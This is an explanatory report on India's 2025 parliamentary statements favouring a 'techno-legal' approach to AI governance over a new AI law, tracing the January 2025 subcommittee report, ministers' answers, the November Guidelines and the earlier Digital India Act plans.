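# India's 2025 statements to Parliament preferring a techno-legal approach to an AI law

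## What did the January 2025 report propose, and what does "techno-legal" mean?

During 2025, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) told members of Parliament that it would govern artificial intelligence (AI) through existing laws and technical tools, a combination it calls "techno-legal". In December it added that India did not need a new AI law covering all sectors "at this stage". That position changed in 2026, when a minister in the same ministry said India needed a law.

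Most of the 2025 statements were written answers. Any member of the Lok Sabha (the lower house) or the Rajya Sabha (the upper house) can put a question to a ministry. Members can follow up orally in the chamber on a starred question, but an unstarred question receives only a written reply. The ministry's junior minister, Jitin Prasada, signed most of the replies on AI, rather than its head, Ashwini Vaishnaw.

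A written answer puts the government's position on the official record but does not make law. It creates no new duties for companies and gives nobody grounds to sue, and the ministry can give a different answer in the next session. Its weight depends on the laws and documents that support it. The 2025 answers were supported by a handful of older statutes and one new document, the "Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development", which MeitY published for comment on 6 January 2025.

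### How the report came about

The government had set up an advisory group to develop what IndiaAI, its AI portal, calls an "AI for India-Specific Regulatory Framework". The government's Principal Scientific Adviser chairs the group, and the relevant ministries have seats on it. On 9 November 2023, MeitY formed a subcommittee under the group. According to the Hindustan Times (2025), its head was Balaraman Ravindran, who runs the data science and AI department and the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, an engineering university.

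MeitY first gave the public until 27 January 2025 to comment, then extended the deadline to 27 February after stakeholders asked for more time (Nagar, 2025, *MeitY extends deadline for public comments*). The Internet Freedom Foundation (2025), an Indian digital-rights organisation that had pressed for the extension, still objected that the ministry took comments only through an online form and only on an English text. The foundation argued that this excluded small businesses, marginalised communities and people who do not speak English. Storyboard18's *Public consultation on AI Governance Guidelines Development completed* cites the ministry as saying it received more than 100 suggestions.

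The report was a subcommittee's advice. The government had not adopted it when ministers began to cite it in Parliament.

### The gaps and the recommendations

The subcommittee began with eight principles. Seven of them (transparency, accountability, safety, privacy, fairness, human-centred values and inclusive innovation) are common in national AI policies. The eighth, "digital by design governance", is more unusual and means that the state should use digital technology to regulate. The subcommittee then checked Indian law against four kinds of harm.

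The report's strongest endorsement of existing law concerned deepfakes, which are synthetic images, audio or video that imitate a real person. According to Rishikaa and Singh (2025), in *MeitY has issued a Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development*, the report found that current statutes are sufficient to detect, prevent, remove and prosecute malicious deepfakes, but that India lacks the technology to spot them before they do serious harm. On cybersecurity, the report listed the incident-reporting rules of CERT-In (the national computer emergency team), the rules protecting critical infrastructure, data protection law and sector regulators' requirements, and called for the authorities to apply all of these more firmly to AI systems.

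The report left copyright much less settled. The subcommittee read the exceptions in the Copyright Act as a closed list that does not cover commercial research, or even non-profit institutional research. On that reading, a developer who trains a model on protected works without permission may infringe. The subcommittee also asked how much human involvement a work needs before anyone can own it. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, called the presumption of infringement premature, because the Act's "fair dealing" clause is more open-ended than the exceptions around it. On bias, the subcommittee said only that someone needs to examine whether current laws can deal with it.

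So the claim that existing law suffices belongs, in the report, to deepfakes. For copyright and bias the subcommittee left the question open.

It made six recommendations, which Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report* gives in close to the original wording:

1. A permanent inter-ministerial committee, with outside experts on it, to coordinate regulators that now handle AI separately.
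2. A technical secretariat inside MeitY to advise the committee and map India's AI industry.
3. A database of AI incidents, which the secretariat would run.
4. Voluntary commitments by industry on transparency, with baseline commitments for highly capable or widely deployed systems.
5. A study by the secretariat of which technological measures suit AI risks.
6. A sub-group to suggest measures for proposed legislation such as the Digital India Act, the planned successor to India's main internet statute.

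None of these would by itself put a new duty on an AI company. According to the Centre for Internet & Society, the subcommittee also advised against giving the committee or the secretariat statutory status for now.

The subcommittee argued that regulation imposes costs on everybody, so "the risk of harm has to be real and specific" before regulation is worth discussing. It also counted lost innovation as a harm, since people may hold back where the law is unclear or has a gap. Where rules were necessary, it preferred to start with rules for particular activities in particular sectors rather than licences for AI companies.

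The incident database was supposed to supply the evidence of actual risk that this test requires. But the Hindustan Times reported that only public bodies would have to report to it at first, while private firms would be encouraged to do so. If companies stay silent, there will be no record of "real and specific" harm to justify regulating them. The Centre for Internet & Society was also concerned that an incident database records harm after it has happened and can't replace assessing a system before it is deployed.

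### What "techno-legal" means

Sridhar (2025), in *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report*, quotes the subcommittee's definition of a techno-legal approach as one where "legal and regulatory regimes are supplemented with appropriate technology layers". The subcommittee reasoned that AI now involves too many models, systems and companies, changing too fast, for what it called "command-and-control" governance, so software would have to take on part of the supervision. Lexplosion's *MeitY invites public comments on AI Governance Guidelines* describes tools that would track the obligations and liabilities of each party in the supply chain.

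The subcommittee suggested starting from an existing MeitY idea, the consent artefact, which is a machine-readable record of what data a person has agreed to share, with whom and for how long. Mondaq's *Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) explains how something similar might work for AI. Every participant, including model developers, companies that build apps on the models and people who use the apps, would get an identity that nobody can alter, and their activities would be recorded under it. When something went wrong, an investigator could follow the records back and establish a chain of liability. The hope is that participants who know this will behave better without being forced to. Because automated tools make mistakes, the subcommittee wanted periodic reviews of their security, accuracy and fairness, and of their effect on free speech and privacy.

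The records in that chain can show who did what, but nothing in the chain creates a duty. A statute or rule still has to make the conduct unlawful, and a court or regulator has to act on it.

Sridhar, who teaches law in Chennai, noticed that "techno-legal" has two possible meanings and that the report does not choose between them. It could mean regulation by design, where developers would have to build legal requirements into their systems. Or it could mean giving regulators better software, and developers might have no new obligations. These are very different policies for a company or for someone harmed by a system.

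In January 2026, a white paper from the Principal Scientific Adviser's office put more emphasis on design in defining the term. According to Asia Insurance Post, it defines "techno-legal" as a model that embeds governance directly into the design and operation of AI systems. The Independent Directors Databank (2026) describes the same paper as building legal obligations into technical design to avoid relying only on regulation after the fact. Members of Parliament could not have used this definition to interpret the answers they received during 2025, because the paper had not yet been published. Like the subcommittee's report, the white paper does not bind developers.

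### A deepfake, from creation to complaint

A hypothetical case shows how the pieces would work together under the law as it stood when the report came out. A man uses photographs of a colleague to make an AI-generated video in which she appears to take a bribe.

Criminal law already applies to him. Section 66D of the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), India's main internet statute, punishes cheating by personation, which would apply if he used the clip to cheat someone. The penal code covers forgery and defamation. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (the DPDP Act), which governs how organisations handle personal data, gives her less protection because the government did not notify the rules under it until November 2025, and the Act exempts what individuals do for personal or domestic purposes. Sridhar also thought it "a big miss" that the subcommittee barely considered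 the use of personal data to train models.

Rishikaa and Singh report that the subcommittee suggested two tools to help here, a watermark that the generator adds as it makes the clip and an identifier that ties the file to the man's account. But the IT Rules of 2021, which set out the duties of online services under the IT Act, did not require the company behind the generator to add either. Someone who runs a downloaded model on his own computer can also leave the watermark out, and a later commentary on Mondaq expresses doubt that truly "indelible" watermarks are achievable in open digital environments.

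Next he posts the clip on a social network. The platform is an "intermediary", a service that carries other people's content. Amnesty International (2026) quotes a list of intermediaries that includes search engines, web hosts, online marketplaces and cyber cafes. Section 79 of the IT Act gives intermediaries "safe harbour", which protects them from liability for what their users post as long as they meet their duties under the IT Rules. These duties include acting to prevent users from spreading harmful content (rule 3(1)(b)) and warning users what will happen if they break the rules (rule 3(1)(c)).

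To find the clip, the platform can use a detector, which estimates whether footage is synthetic, or a provenance record such as Content Credentials, an open standard that logs a file's origin and edits. Neither is conclusive. WITNESS (2025), a human-rights organisation that works with video, told MeitY later in the year that AI detection "is not an exact science". DeepStrat's *India's Draft SGI Rules* adds that current detection models mostly target English, a serious weakness in a country where most people speak other languages. A file with no provenance record might be a fake, or it might be an ordinary video from an old phone.

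The subcommittee observed that AI providers, such as the company that made the generator, cannot claim safe harbour by default, because in many cases they select or modify content, which an intermediary must not do if it wants protection. Lacking safe harbour does not oblige a provider to watermark, test or refuse the request, and the duties in the IT Rules fall on intermediaries. Sam Gregory, who directs WITNESS, objected that "We cannot regulate AI by only regulating intermediaries".

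Then someone forwards the clip through an end-to-end encrypted messaging app, whose operator cannot read the messages. According to the Cell for Law and Technology, NLIU Bhopal's *Submission of Comments from Public on the Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), the subcommittee envisaged tracing "unlawful information" through AI developers and deployers after a valid government request, to prevent, investigate or prosecute harms and crimes. The Cell, a group at a national law university, complained that the report did not define "unlawful information" or "security incidents", so users could not foresee what might expose them to liability. Access Now (2025), an international digital-rights organisation, objected that an encrypted service would have to change its architecture to give every user a unique identifier and track chains of messages, and would stop offering the privacy people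 use it for. It proposed better reporting channels within the apps, and provenance tools that let users check a file.

Finally, the colleague sees the clip and complains to the social network. The law is strongest at this stage. Rule 3(2)(b) required the platform to remove impersonating or morphed content within 24 hours, and a platform that ignored her complaint put its safe harbour at risk. Removal doesn't depend on automated detection, because she has found the clip herself. But she has to complain to each platform separately, and by then people have watched the clip. On the encrypted app, the operator can't see the message unless a user reports it. Identifying the man is a job for the police. They may have an identifier to trace if he used a commercial service, but probably won't if he used a downloaded model.

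### Does existing law suffice?

Existing law helps this victim a fair amount, but less than the subcommittee's list of statutes suggests. The list included section 66E of the IT Act, which Lexplosion summarises as a ban on capturing and publishing private images without consent. But the section covers only images of a person's "private area", so it does not apply to the bribe video or any other deepfake that humiliates a person with their clothes on. Sections 67A and 67B, which deal with sexual material, do not help either. She can still use forgery, defamation and the takedown rule, but she has to put her remedy together from laws that Parliament wrote for other purposes. The Cell for Law and Technology pointed out that the subcommittee never addressed whether India needs a specific deepfake law, or at least a set of rules, even though deepfakes had peaked during the country's elections.

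In their submission, *The Centre for Internet and Society's comments and recommendations*, Mohandas, Sengupta and Sinha (2025) did not dispute that plenty of law exists, but asked whether anyone knew how it applied and whether the regulators could enforce it. They wanted the government to map central and state regulations and assess existing regulators' capacity before turning to techno-legal measures. They noted that in healthcare, several laws, policies and regulators overlap, sometimes without referring to one another. They also warned that a programme in Andhra Pradesh that put land records on a blockchain had some success but weakened local institutions and excluded marginalised people.

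The Internet Freedom Foundation went further than either, arguing that India's laws on cybercrime, data protection and intellectual property are based on the assumption that a human makes the decisions. Its hardest example is proxy discrimination, where a system is not given an applicant's caste or religion but relies on other data closely correlated with them. No official decided to discriminate, and the rejected applicant cannot know that it happened. The foundation wanted legislation requiring external audits and algorithmic impact assessments, with stricter rules for high-risk uses such as policing and welfare than for simple chatbots.

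Other responses argued for restraint. USISPF (2025), a US-India business forum, agreed with the subcommittee that applying existing laws is preferable to making new ones, because regulation carries costs. It also favoured an incident database that encourages reporting rather than punishing it. In a column for Mint, the technology lawyer Rahul Matthan thought the subcommittee had already conceded too much to the case for regulation. He wrote that it relied on principles from rich countries, whose trade-offs between risk and reward suit their own stage of development, and that the result would hold back India's AI industry.

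The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, made the fullest argument against a separate AI law in *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025). It called "AI" a marketing term for many kinds of computing, and argued that a law about it would amount to a law about all digital technology. The group preferred to regulate a diagnostic tool like a medicine and a navigation system like other aviation equipment, and to let contracts settle much of the liability. Gender discrimination is already illegal in India, so anyone who can prove that a system discriminates can challenge it under existing law. But the group also doubted the "techno" half of the policy, writing that watermarks, labels and fact-checking tools may not be enough to deal with bias, misuse and gaps in accountability.

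The words "can prove" matter because the two camps disagree less than they seem to about what the law should forbid, and more about who has to produce the evidence. A woman refused a loan because of a lender's model can see the refusal but not the model. Mandatory audits would produce evidence even if the lender objected, while the subcommittee's voluntary commitments would produce it only from willing companies, which are probably not the ones she needs it from. The critics have the better argument here, at least on bias, where the subcommittee itself did not claim that the law was adequate.

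A commentator who accepted the subcommittee's view of deepfakes remarked in Inc42's *How MeitY's Draft AI Guidelines Ensure A Transparent Route Towards Accountable Innovation* that the report calls the legal framework adequate without specifying how to implement it better. In October 2025 MeitY drafted new rules for synthetic media, and the Internet Freedom Foundation said that they contradicted the January finding, according to CADE's *IFF issues initial statement on India's draft information technology amendment rules, 2025* (2025). The foundation's criticism is partly right. Amending rules under the existing IT Act is consistent with not wanting a new statute, but it is harder to reconcile with the view that, for deepfakes, the law was already sufficient and only the technology was missing.

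## What did ministers tell Parliament during 2025?

Members of Parliament questioned MeitY about AI in all three of the year's sessions: the budget session in February and March, the monsoon session in July and August, and the winter session in December. Jitin Prasada gave all the replies in this table.

| Date | House and question | Member | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Rajya Sabha | S. Niranjan Reddy | Scraping user data to train AI |
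| 19 March | Lok Sabha 3090 | Anurag Singh Thakur | Definition of AI, high-risk uses, liability |
| 19 March | Lok Sabha 3130 | Krishna Prasad Tenneti | Regulatory framework, deepfake cases |
| 21 March | Rajya Sabha 2463 | Sujeet Kumar | Privacy and bias |
| 23 July | Lok Sabha 533 | Kodikunnil Suresh | A specific law on misuse |
| 30 July | Lok Sabha 1632 | Amrinder Singh Raja Warring | Generative AI in public services |
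| 30 July | Lok Sabha 1800 | Yaduveer Wadiyar | Evaluating high-impact models |
| 8 August | Rajya Sabha | – | Deepfakes and cybercrime |
| 3 December | Lok Sabha 556 | Vishnu Dayal Ram | AI audits |
| 3 December | Lok Sabha 626 | Nishikant Dubey | Ethical certification project |
| 19 December | Rajya Sabha | – | AI Governance Guidelines |

The members usually asked four or five questions at once, and Prasada usually replied to them together, under a heading such as "(a) to (d)". He skipped several questions, which a reader can easily miss in this format.

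### February and March: the report "recommends"

In February, Reddy asked what the ministry was doing about social media companies that scrape people's public data to train AI models. He wanted the companies to be open about the scraping and to get informed consent first. Prasada restated the ministry's position, according to Storyboard18's *MeitY reiterates its stance on web scrapping of personal data*.

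In a question in March, Thakur described "AI" as mainly a marketing term for advanced machine learning and asked what definition the new guidelines used. He also asked how the government would separate high-risk from low-risk uses in fields such as healthcare and aviation, and whether contracts would settle most liability for AI or the state would have to intervene. The Internet Governance Project made the same points in its response to the January 2025 report, including the marketing term and the aviation example, so Thakur may have been drawing on its work.

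Prasada replied in MeitY's *एआई के उपयोग से उत्पन्न होने वाली देयताएं* (2025) ("Liabilities arising from the use of AI"). He relayed the subcommittee's view that a good definition of AI would reflect both its technical capabilities and its social and economic effects, and would stay adaptable, but he did not give one. He wrote that the report recommended a techno-legal approach because the technology keeps changing, and that the public consultation had ended with more than 100 suggestions.

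He did not explain how to tell a high-risk use from a low-risk one. Despite the title, he also did not say who would be liable when an AI system causes harm. He came closest when he mentioned two existing rules. Intermediaries lose their safe harbour if they neglect their duties under the IT Rules, and organisations that handle personal data are accountable for it under the DPDP Act. Neither rule settles whether a hospital or its software supplier should compensate a patient after a diagnostic system misses a tumour.

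On the same day, Tenneti asked how many deepfake cases, charge sheets and convictions the police had recorded in each state over the previous three years. Prasada replied in MeitY's *कृत्रिम बुद्धिमत्ता विनियामक संरचना* (2025) ("Regulatory framework for artificial intelligence") that the ministry had no information. India's police answer to the state governments, and MeitY does not compile crime statistics. But the subcommittee had wanted evidence of "real and specific" harm before anyone discussed regulation, and the ministry in charge of that policy could not say how often the police had charged anyone over a deepfake. Prasada did not use the term "techno-legal" in this answer, which mostly listed the work of CERT-In, such as a certificate for security professionals who protect AI systems, and India's signature on a French analysis of the cyber risks of AI.

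Two days later Kumar asked in the Rajya Sabha about bias in algorithms that make decisions affecting people's lives and, if the ministry was doing nothing about it, why not. The reply, MeitY's *Safeguarding Privacy and Addressing Bias in AI Applications* (2025), has the clearest English version of the March wording: "the report recommends adoption of a techno legal approach to AI regulation". On bias, Prasada cited only research projects. On privacy, he cited the IT Act and the DPDP Act. He said the DPDP Act "provides a comprehensive framework" for protecting personal data, though it was not yet in operation.

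### July and August: a pillar of the strategy

In July, Suresh asked whether the government had proposed a specific law to punish misuse of AI, whether it had prosecuted anybody, and when it would finish a comprehensive framework. MeitY's *कृत्रिम बुद्धिमत्ता का दुरुपयोग* (2025) ("Misuse of artificial intelligence") contains no timetable or prosecution figures. Prasada listed existing offences, including identity theft, cheating by personation and publishing obscene material under the IT Act, and organised crime, cheating and defamation under the penal code of 2023. He also listed the 24-hour takedown rule, a committee that hears appeals from users whose complaints a platform has handled badly, and a cybercrime helpline.

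Suresh had asked about deepfakes, algorithmic bias, automated surveillance and cyber fraud. Prasada's list was strongest on deepfakes and fraud, which both involve deliberate deception. On bias, he mentioned research projects and said the agency that runs India's national identity scheme was working on it. He said nothing about automated surveillance.

A week later Wadiyar asked whether the government would introduce technical standards and institutions to evaluate high-impact AI models in the public sector. In MeitY's *हाइ-इंपेक्ट एआई मॉडल का मूल्यांकन* (2025) ("Evaluation of high-impact AI models"), Prasada named a 2023 standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems, which was written mainly for telecommunications. He also named the Indian edition of an international report that gives an overview of ethical and social concerns. He did not say whether a government department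 would have to evaluate a model before using it on the public.

Prasada also changes the wording in his July answer. He repeats that the report recommends a techno-legal approach, but further down he calls a "balanced and pragmatic" techno-legal approach a key pillar of India's AI strategy and adds that effective governance of AI has to go beyond making laws. He mentions no government decision between March and July to adopt the recommendation. MeitY set up the committee to draft the national guidelines, the strategy's main document, only in July, according to a law firm's summary, JSA's *India Artificial Intelligence Governance Guidelines* (2025). The guidelines had therefore not been written when Prasada called the approach a pillar of the strategy.

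LatestLY's *India to Host AI Impact Summit in February 2026*, an agency report from the same day, gives a third version, in which India "is developing" a techno-legal approach. The agency attributed this to Vaishnaw, although Prasada signed the answer to Wadiyar. Three versions on one day seem more likely to have come from officials updating stock paragraphs at different speeds than from a formal decision ministers had just taken.

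Also on 30 July, Warring asked whether the government had ethical guidelines for generative AI in public services. In his reply, MeitY's *जनरेटिव एआई के उपयोग के लिए दिशानिर्देश* (2025) ("Guidelines for the use of generative AI"), Prasada cited three CERT-In documents on security but no ethical guidelines. Warring also asked about a national data governance framework that the government had published in draft in May 2022. Prasada wrote that after discussion the government had decided to continue sharing non-sensitive data under a 2012 policy instead.

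On 8 August, Prasada told the Rajya Sabha that India's cyber laws and institutions were "well-equipped to tackle evolving online harms and cyber crimes" (Lokmat Times, *India well-equipped to tackle evolving online harms, cyber crimes*, 2025). Less than three months later, his ministry drafted new rules on synthetic media.

### The eight Responsible AI projects

Apart from existing law, Prasada most often cited eight research projects that the government had selected under the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme that the cabinet approved in March 2024. MeitY listed the projects in an annex to the answer to Thakur and explained the purpose of each in the annex to the answer to Wadiyar.

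Researchers at IIT Jodhpur are working on "machine unlearning", which means making a trained model behave as though it had never seen certain data. Complying with the DPDP Act will require something like this, because an organisation must normally erase a person's data when she withdraws her consent, and deleting her record from a database does not remove what a model has learned from it. The team wants to remove chosen material from open-source generative models without damaging their performance on everything else.

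Another project, Nishpaksh (Hindi for "impartial"), is a set of tools for testing whether a model treats people fairly. IIIT Delhi, a technical institute, leads it with the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, the government body whose fairness standard Prasada had cited to Wadiyar. The planned certification process has three stages, starting with the risk of bias in a system and ending with tests for it. A separate project, ParakhAI, is a toolkit for involving citizens in designing and auditing systems that make decisions about them.

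One of the eight projects looks out of place on a list of safeguards because it is a surveillance tool. A defence institute in Pune and a private company are building models that analyse what people are doing in crowded places, for security purposes. According to the project's title, the models will be explainable and protect privacy, which would be better than crowd monitoring that does neither. Prasada sent the Lok Sabha the project's description a week after passing over Suresh's question about automated surveillance.

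In December, Dubey asked for the targets and deadlines of two of the projects. MeitY's *एआई एथिकल सर्टिफिकेशन परियोजना* (2025) ("AI ethical certification project") lists what the Nishpaksh team will deliver, including an open-source toolbox and test reports, but gives no dates. IIT Delhi leads the other project, on federated learning, which trains a model on data held in many places without collecting it in one place. Prasada gave no dates for that project either.

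These are sensible things to fund, and a regulator that wanted to test a model for bias would need tools like Nishpaksh. But Prasada did not write in these answers that a company or government department would have to use any of them, so a lender that suspects its model is unfair can choose not to.

### The AI Governance Guidelines

MeitY released the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025, ten months after the subcommittee's report. At the launch, the Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, called "Do No Harm" the core principle and emphasised sandboxes, where companies can test new systems under supervision, according to the government's Press Information Bureau (2025). The Guidelines have seven principles, or "sutras", which JSA traces to a report by a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank.

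In his foreword to MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), Sood describes a techno-legal framework "supported by voluntary measures" and by digital public infrastructure, shared systems such as India's digital identity and payment networks. An AI Governance Group and a Technology & Policy Expert Committee would oversee the strategy, while an AI Safety Institute would do technical testing and research. This arrangement resembles the committee and secretariat that the subcommittee proposed in January.

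JSA calls the philosophy behind all this "agile, balanced and pro-innovation". The term "pro-innovation" does not appear in Prasada's English answers to Kumar and Ram, or in the text of 19 December, which uses "balanced and pragmatic". But in July he told both Wadiyar and Warring, in Hindi, that the government's approach was inclusive and नवाचार-अनुकूल ("innovation-friendly"). So "pro-innovation" is a reasonable description of what he told Parliament, but not a direct quotation.

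### December: audits and a "totally new regime"

On 3 December Ram asked whether the government had set up any way to audit AI systems that process personal data, and whether any independent bodies were monitoring them. Prasada replied in MeitY's *Accountability and Audit Mechanisms for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the DPDP Act requires every "Significant Data Fiduciary" to appoint an independent data auditor. A data fiduciary is an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and the government can designate some as significant.

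This answers part of the question, since Ram had asked about personal data. But the organisation picks its own auditor, who checks whether it complies with the DPDP Act. A data protection audit could find nothing wrong with a lender that gets proper consent and stores data securely, but uses a model that turns down nearly everyone from one poor district. Prasada did not say whether any public body audits AI systems, and he did not mention the Guidelines, which his ministry had published four weeks earlier.

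He also wrote that data rules from 2011 would stay in force "until the obligations under the DPDP Act come into effect". Because those obligations had not yet taken effect, no organisation had to appoint the auditors he described.

Vaishnaw made a broader claim in an oral reply that day to a Lok Sabha member worried about privacy, saying that the Act covers all AI apps and models, according to The Tribune's *AI apps, AI models covered under latest personal data protection law*. Republic World's *AI Apps, AI Models Covered Under Latest Personal Data Protection Law* (2025) quotes him as saying that it had "created a totally new regime of protection for the citizens' data". On Prasada's account, however, the Act's main duties had not yet started.

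In another oral reply, Vaishnaw called fake news and deepfakes a "serious threat" to democracy and pointed to the draft rules on labelling and faster takedowns, according to *IT Minister Vaishnaw Warns Deepfakes Threaten Democracy* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. At least on deepfakes, he now wanted more than the existing law, which his deputy had called well-equipped in August.

Outside Parliament, S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, gave the plainest explanation of its reluctance to legislate. He told an industry meeting on 16 December that the government would avoid new AI laws unless they were "absolutely necessary". The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025) reports him saying that India already has many laws and that he is always inclined to avoid adding another. The following July, he announced that the ministry would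 begin drafting AI regulation, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026).

### The reply of 19 December

Three days after Krishnan's speech, Prasada gave the Rajya Sabha the fullest statement of the policy. In March he had only relayed the recommendations in the subcommittee's January report. This time he presented the approach as the government's own, writing that the government "has taken a balanced and pragmatic techno-legal approach". The official release, Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), omits the question number and the name of the member who asked.

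Prasada was more guarded about legislation. He wrote that, according to the Guidelines, "a new horizontal AI law is not required at this stage", and added that this was in line with the government's overall approach. A horizontal law is a single statute for AI in every sector. He therefore left room for a law on AI in one sector, amendments to existing statutes, or a horizontal law later. He did not say what would lead the government to reconsider.

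His claim about high-risk systems is harder to defend. Prasada wrote that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". He also wrote that they introduce no new statutory mechanisms "such as independent audits, appeals, or new oversight bodies" and rely on existing laws enforced by sector regulators. But the Guidelines are not binding, so they cannot stop anyone from deploying a system. If banking rules forbid a bank to use a certain model, that restriction would exist without the Guidelines. An employer that screens job applicants with software has no equivalent regulator, and nothing in the reply would restrict it. Prasada also did not say which systems count as high-risk, which Thakur had asked him nine months earlier.

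Prasada's statement about oversight bodies needs qualifying, because the Guidelines provide for new bodies. A Press Information Bureau backgrounder from February 2026 describes the AI Governance Group, the expert committee and the AI Safety Institute as "new institutions". The two statements are compatible if Prasada meant bodies with statutory powers. The new institutions can coordinate, advise and test, but the Guidelines give people harmed by an AI system no right of appeal to any of them.

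### A bill with penalties

Bharti Pardhi, a Lok Sabha member from the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party, took a quite different approach from ministers and introduced a bill on AI with penalties of up to 5 crore rupees (50 million rupees). She is not a minister, so the bill did not commit the government, and bills from ordinary members almost never become law in India.

Parliament cannot sensibly fine a company for misusing AI without specifying in the bill what the company must do, who decides whether it has failed, and where it can appeal. Prasada could leave these matters open in a written answer.

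## How does this fit with the earlier plan for a Digital India Act?

Two years before Prasada's techno-legal answers, the same ministry, MeitY, planned to regulate some AI by statute. On 9 March 2023, when Rajeev Chandrasekhar was its junior minister, it held a consultation in Bengaluru on a Digital India Act that would replace the IT Act. It released its slides the next day, according to Inc42's *Digital India Act*.

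### The 2023 proposal

In its slides *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* (2023), MeitY argued that the IT Act was written for an earlier internet. India had 5.5 million people online in 2000 and 850 million by 2023. The ministry listed the Act's weaknesses, including a lack of adequate rules for assessing "high risk automated-decision making systems". The new Act would have ten parts, including one called "Emerging Technologies, Risks and Guard Rails".

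The main AI proposal is a single bullet point. The Act would define "hi-risk AI systems" and regulate them through a "legal, institutional quality testing framework". The framework would cover algorithmic accountability (who answers for what an automated system does), undiscovered security flaws, and the use of AI to target advertising and moderate content.

Other slides relevant to AI proposed rights against discrimination and automated decision-making, algorithmic transparency, and periodic risk assessments by digital companies. MeitY also wanted a dedicated agency to investigate, a specialised body to settle disputes, and penalties high enough to deter. It listed AI as a type of intermediary and asked whether intermediaries should have safe harbour at all. Under such a law, a woman whom a lender denied a loan using its model might have had a right to contest the decision and an agency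 to investigate it.

But this was far from a draft bill. MeitY did not say which systems were high-risk, who would test them, or whether the tests would come before or after release. It was much more specific about spy-camera glasses, which would face strict regulation before they reached the market, identity checks on buyers, and criminal penalties. The ministry also wanted the Act to set out broad principles and leave the details to rules that it could update quickly. Even after Parliament passed the Act, AI companies would probably not have known their duties until the rules were issued.

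The slides listed a draft bill as the second of five next steps, after a study of foreign laws. Sulata Deo, a Rajya Sabha member, asked about a Digital India Bill that she said had been due the previous winter. Chandrasekhar replied on 24 March, in MeitY's *Digital India Bill* (2023), that the ministry had not published a draft. The Leaflet then expected one in the first week of June. On 21 July another member, Vivek Tankha, asked for the bill's main provisions. Chandrasekhar replied, in MeitY's *Provisions of Digital India Bill and Data Protection Bill* (2023), that there was still no published draft, so the question did not arise.

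At a technology conference on 6 December 2023, he said "We have the draft ready". But he did not expect Parliament to pass it before the 2024 election, because the prime minister insisted on extensive consultation over digital laws, according to Rediff's *Digital India Act won't be in place before 2024 election* (2023). A draft apparently existed inside the government, but the lawyers Mandal and Rishikaa wrote in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) that none had circulated. Without a public draft, outsiders cannot tell whether the proposal on high-risk AI was ever written into it.

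### "Not considering bringing a law"

On 5 April 2023, less than four weeks after the Bengaluru meeting, Vaishnaw gave the Lok Sabha a written answer that seems to contradict the slides. He wrote that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence". Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI* names Shyam Singh Yadav as the member who asked, and notes that the head of Zoho, an Indian software company, had urged the government a few days earlier to regulate AI.

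Vaishnaw acknowledged the risks of bias, privacy violations, opaque systems and doubt about who is responsible for harm, according to Business Standard's *Govt not considering to regulate artificial intelligence growth*. To address them, he pointed to efforts to standardise responsible AI and to papers by NITI Aayog, a government think tank.

The two statements are compatible if "a law" means a law specifically about AI. The Digital India Act was planned as a general internet law that would cover AI among other subjects. "Regulating the growth" of AI could also mean limiting how much AI people build, and a test for high-risk systems wouldn't necessarily do that.

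This distinction matters much less to the companies that have to obey a law than to the people who draft it. If the Digital India Act had classed software that looks for tumours in hospital scans as high-risk and required its seller to test it, the seller would have faced the same costs and penalties as under an AI law with the same rules. But a general law can use one regulator and one set of procedures for many online harms, while an AI law may need its own. AI clauses in a long bill that also covers fake news, children's safety and competition may also get less scrutiny from Parliament.

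So Vaishnaw's answer was probably accurate, but it was incomplete. Yadav had asked about steps to regulate AI, and the ministry had just publicly proposed one. The Press Trust of India report on the answer, carried by Business Standard, does not mention the Digital India Act.

The same distinction applies to the December 2025 answer, in which Prasada said only that India did not need a *horizontal* AI law at that stage. This would have been true even if the government had a draft Digital India Bill ready that included a part on high-risk AI.

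Chandrasekhar's statements were also hard to reconcile. At the conference on 6 December 2023, he complained that the IT Act did not contain the word "internet" and said there was a consensus for replacing it. In a written answer for the same day, MeitY's *Problems Arising by the Use of AI* (2023), he told the Lok Sabha that emerging technologies needed a framework with guardrails, and that the government had "already established a framework" to protect users through the IT Act and IT Rules. He did not mention the Digital India Act, which was supposed to replace them.

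The government did assess some of its own AI projects. In August 2023 Chandrasekhar told Sukanta Majumdar, a Lok Sabha member, that the National Informatics Centre, the government's IT agency, checked whether there was enough good data to train and deploy a model. He added that the reports were not public (MeitY, *AI Solution*, 2023). These checks covered whether a project was feasible, not whether the finished system would treat people fairly.

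### From "explicit permission" to "a lot of consensus"

On 1 March 2024 MeitY issued an advisory stricter than anything on the slides. It told intermediaries and platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to users in India. On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory with a version that did not require permission, "presumably due to industry concerns", according to the law firm AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024).

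Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, took the reversal as a sign of the government's agility. Correcting the mistake within two weeks was better than defending it, but the episode also shows an advantage of the slower legislative process. Chandrasekhar had told Deo that the government publishes proposed legislation for comment before sending it to the cabinet. If MeitY had put the permission rule in a draft bill, companies could have objected before having to work out whether to comply.

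In July 2024 Prasada, by then junior minister, told the Lok Sabha about the advisory group for an "India specific Regulatory AI framework". A subcommittee of that group later wrote the January 2025 report. Despite the word "regulatory", the terms of reference he described in MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) were about ethical guidelines suited to India.

Members pressed harder in the winter session. *Indian MPs are also curious about AI*, from the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras, found about 100 questions on AI across all ministries. Three exchanges in eight days concerned a law or a regulator.

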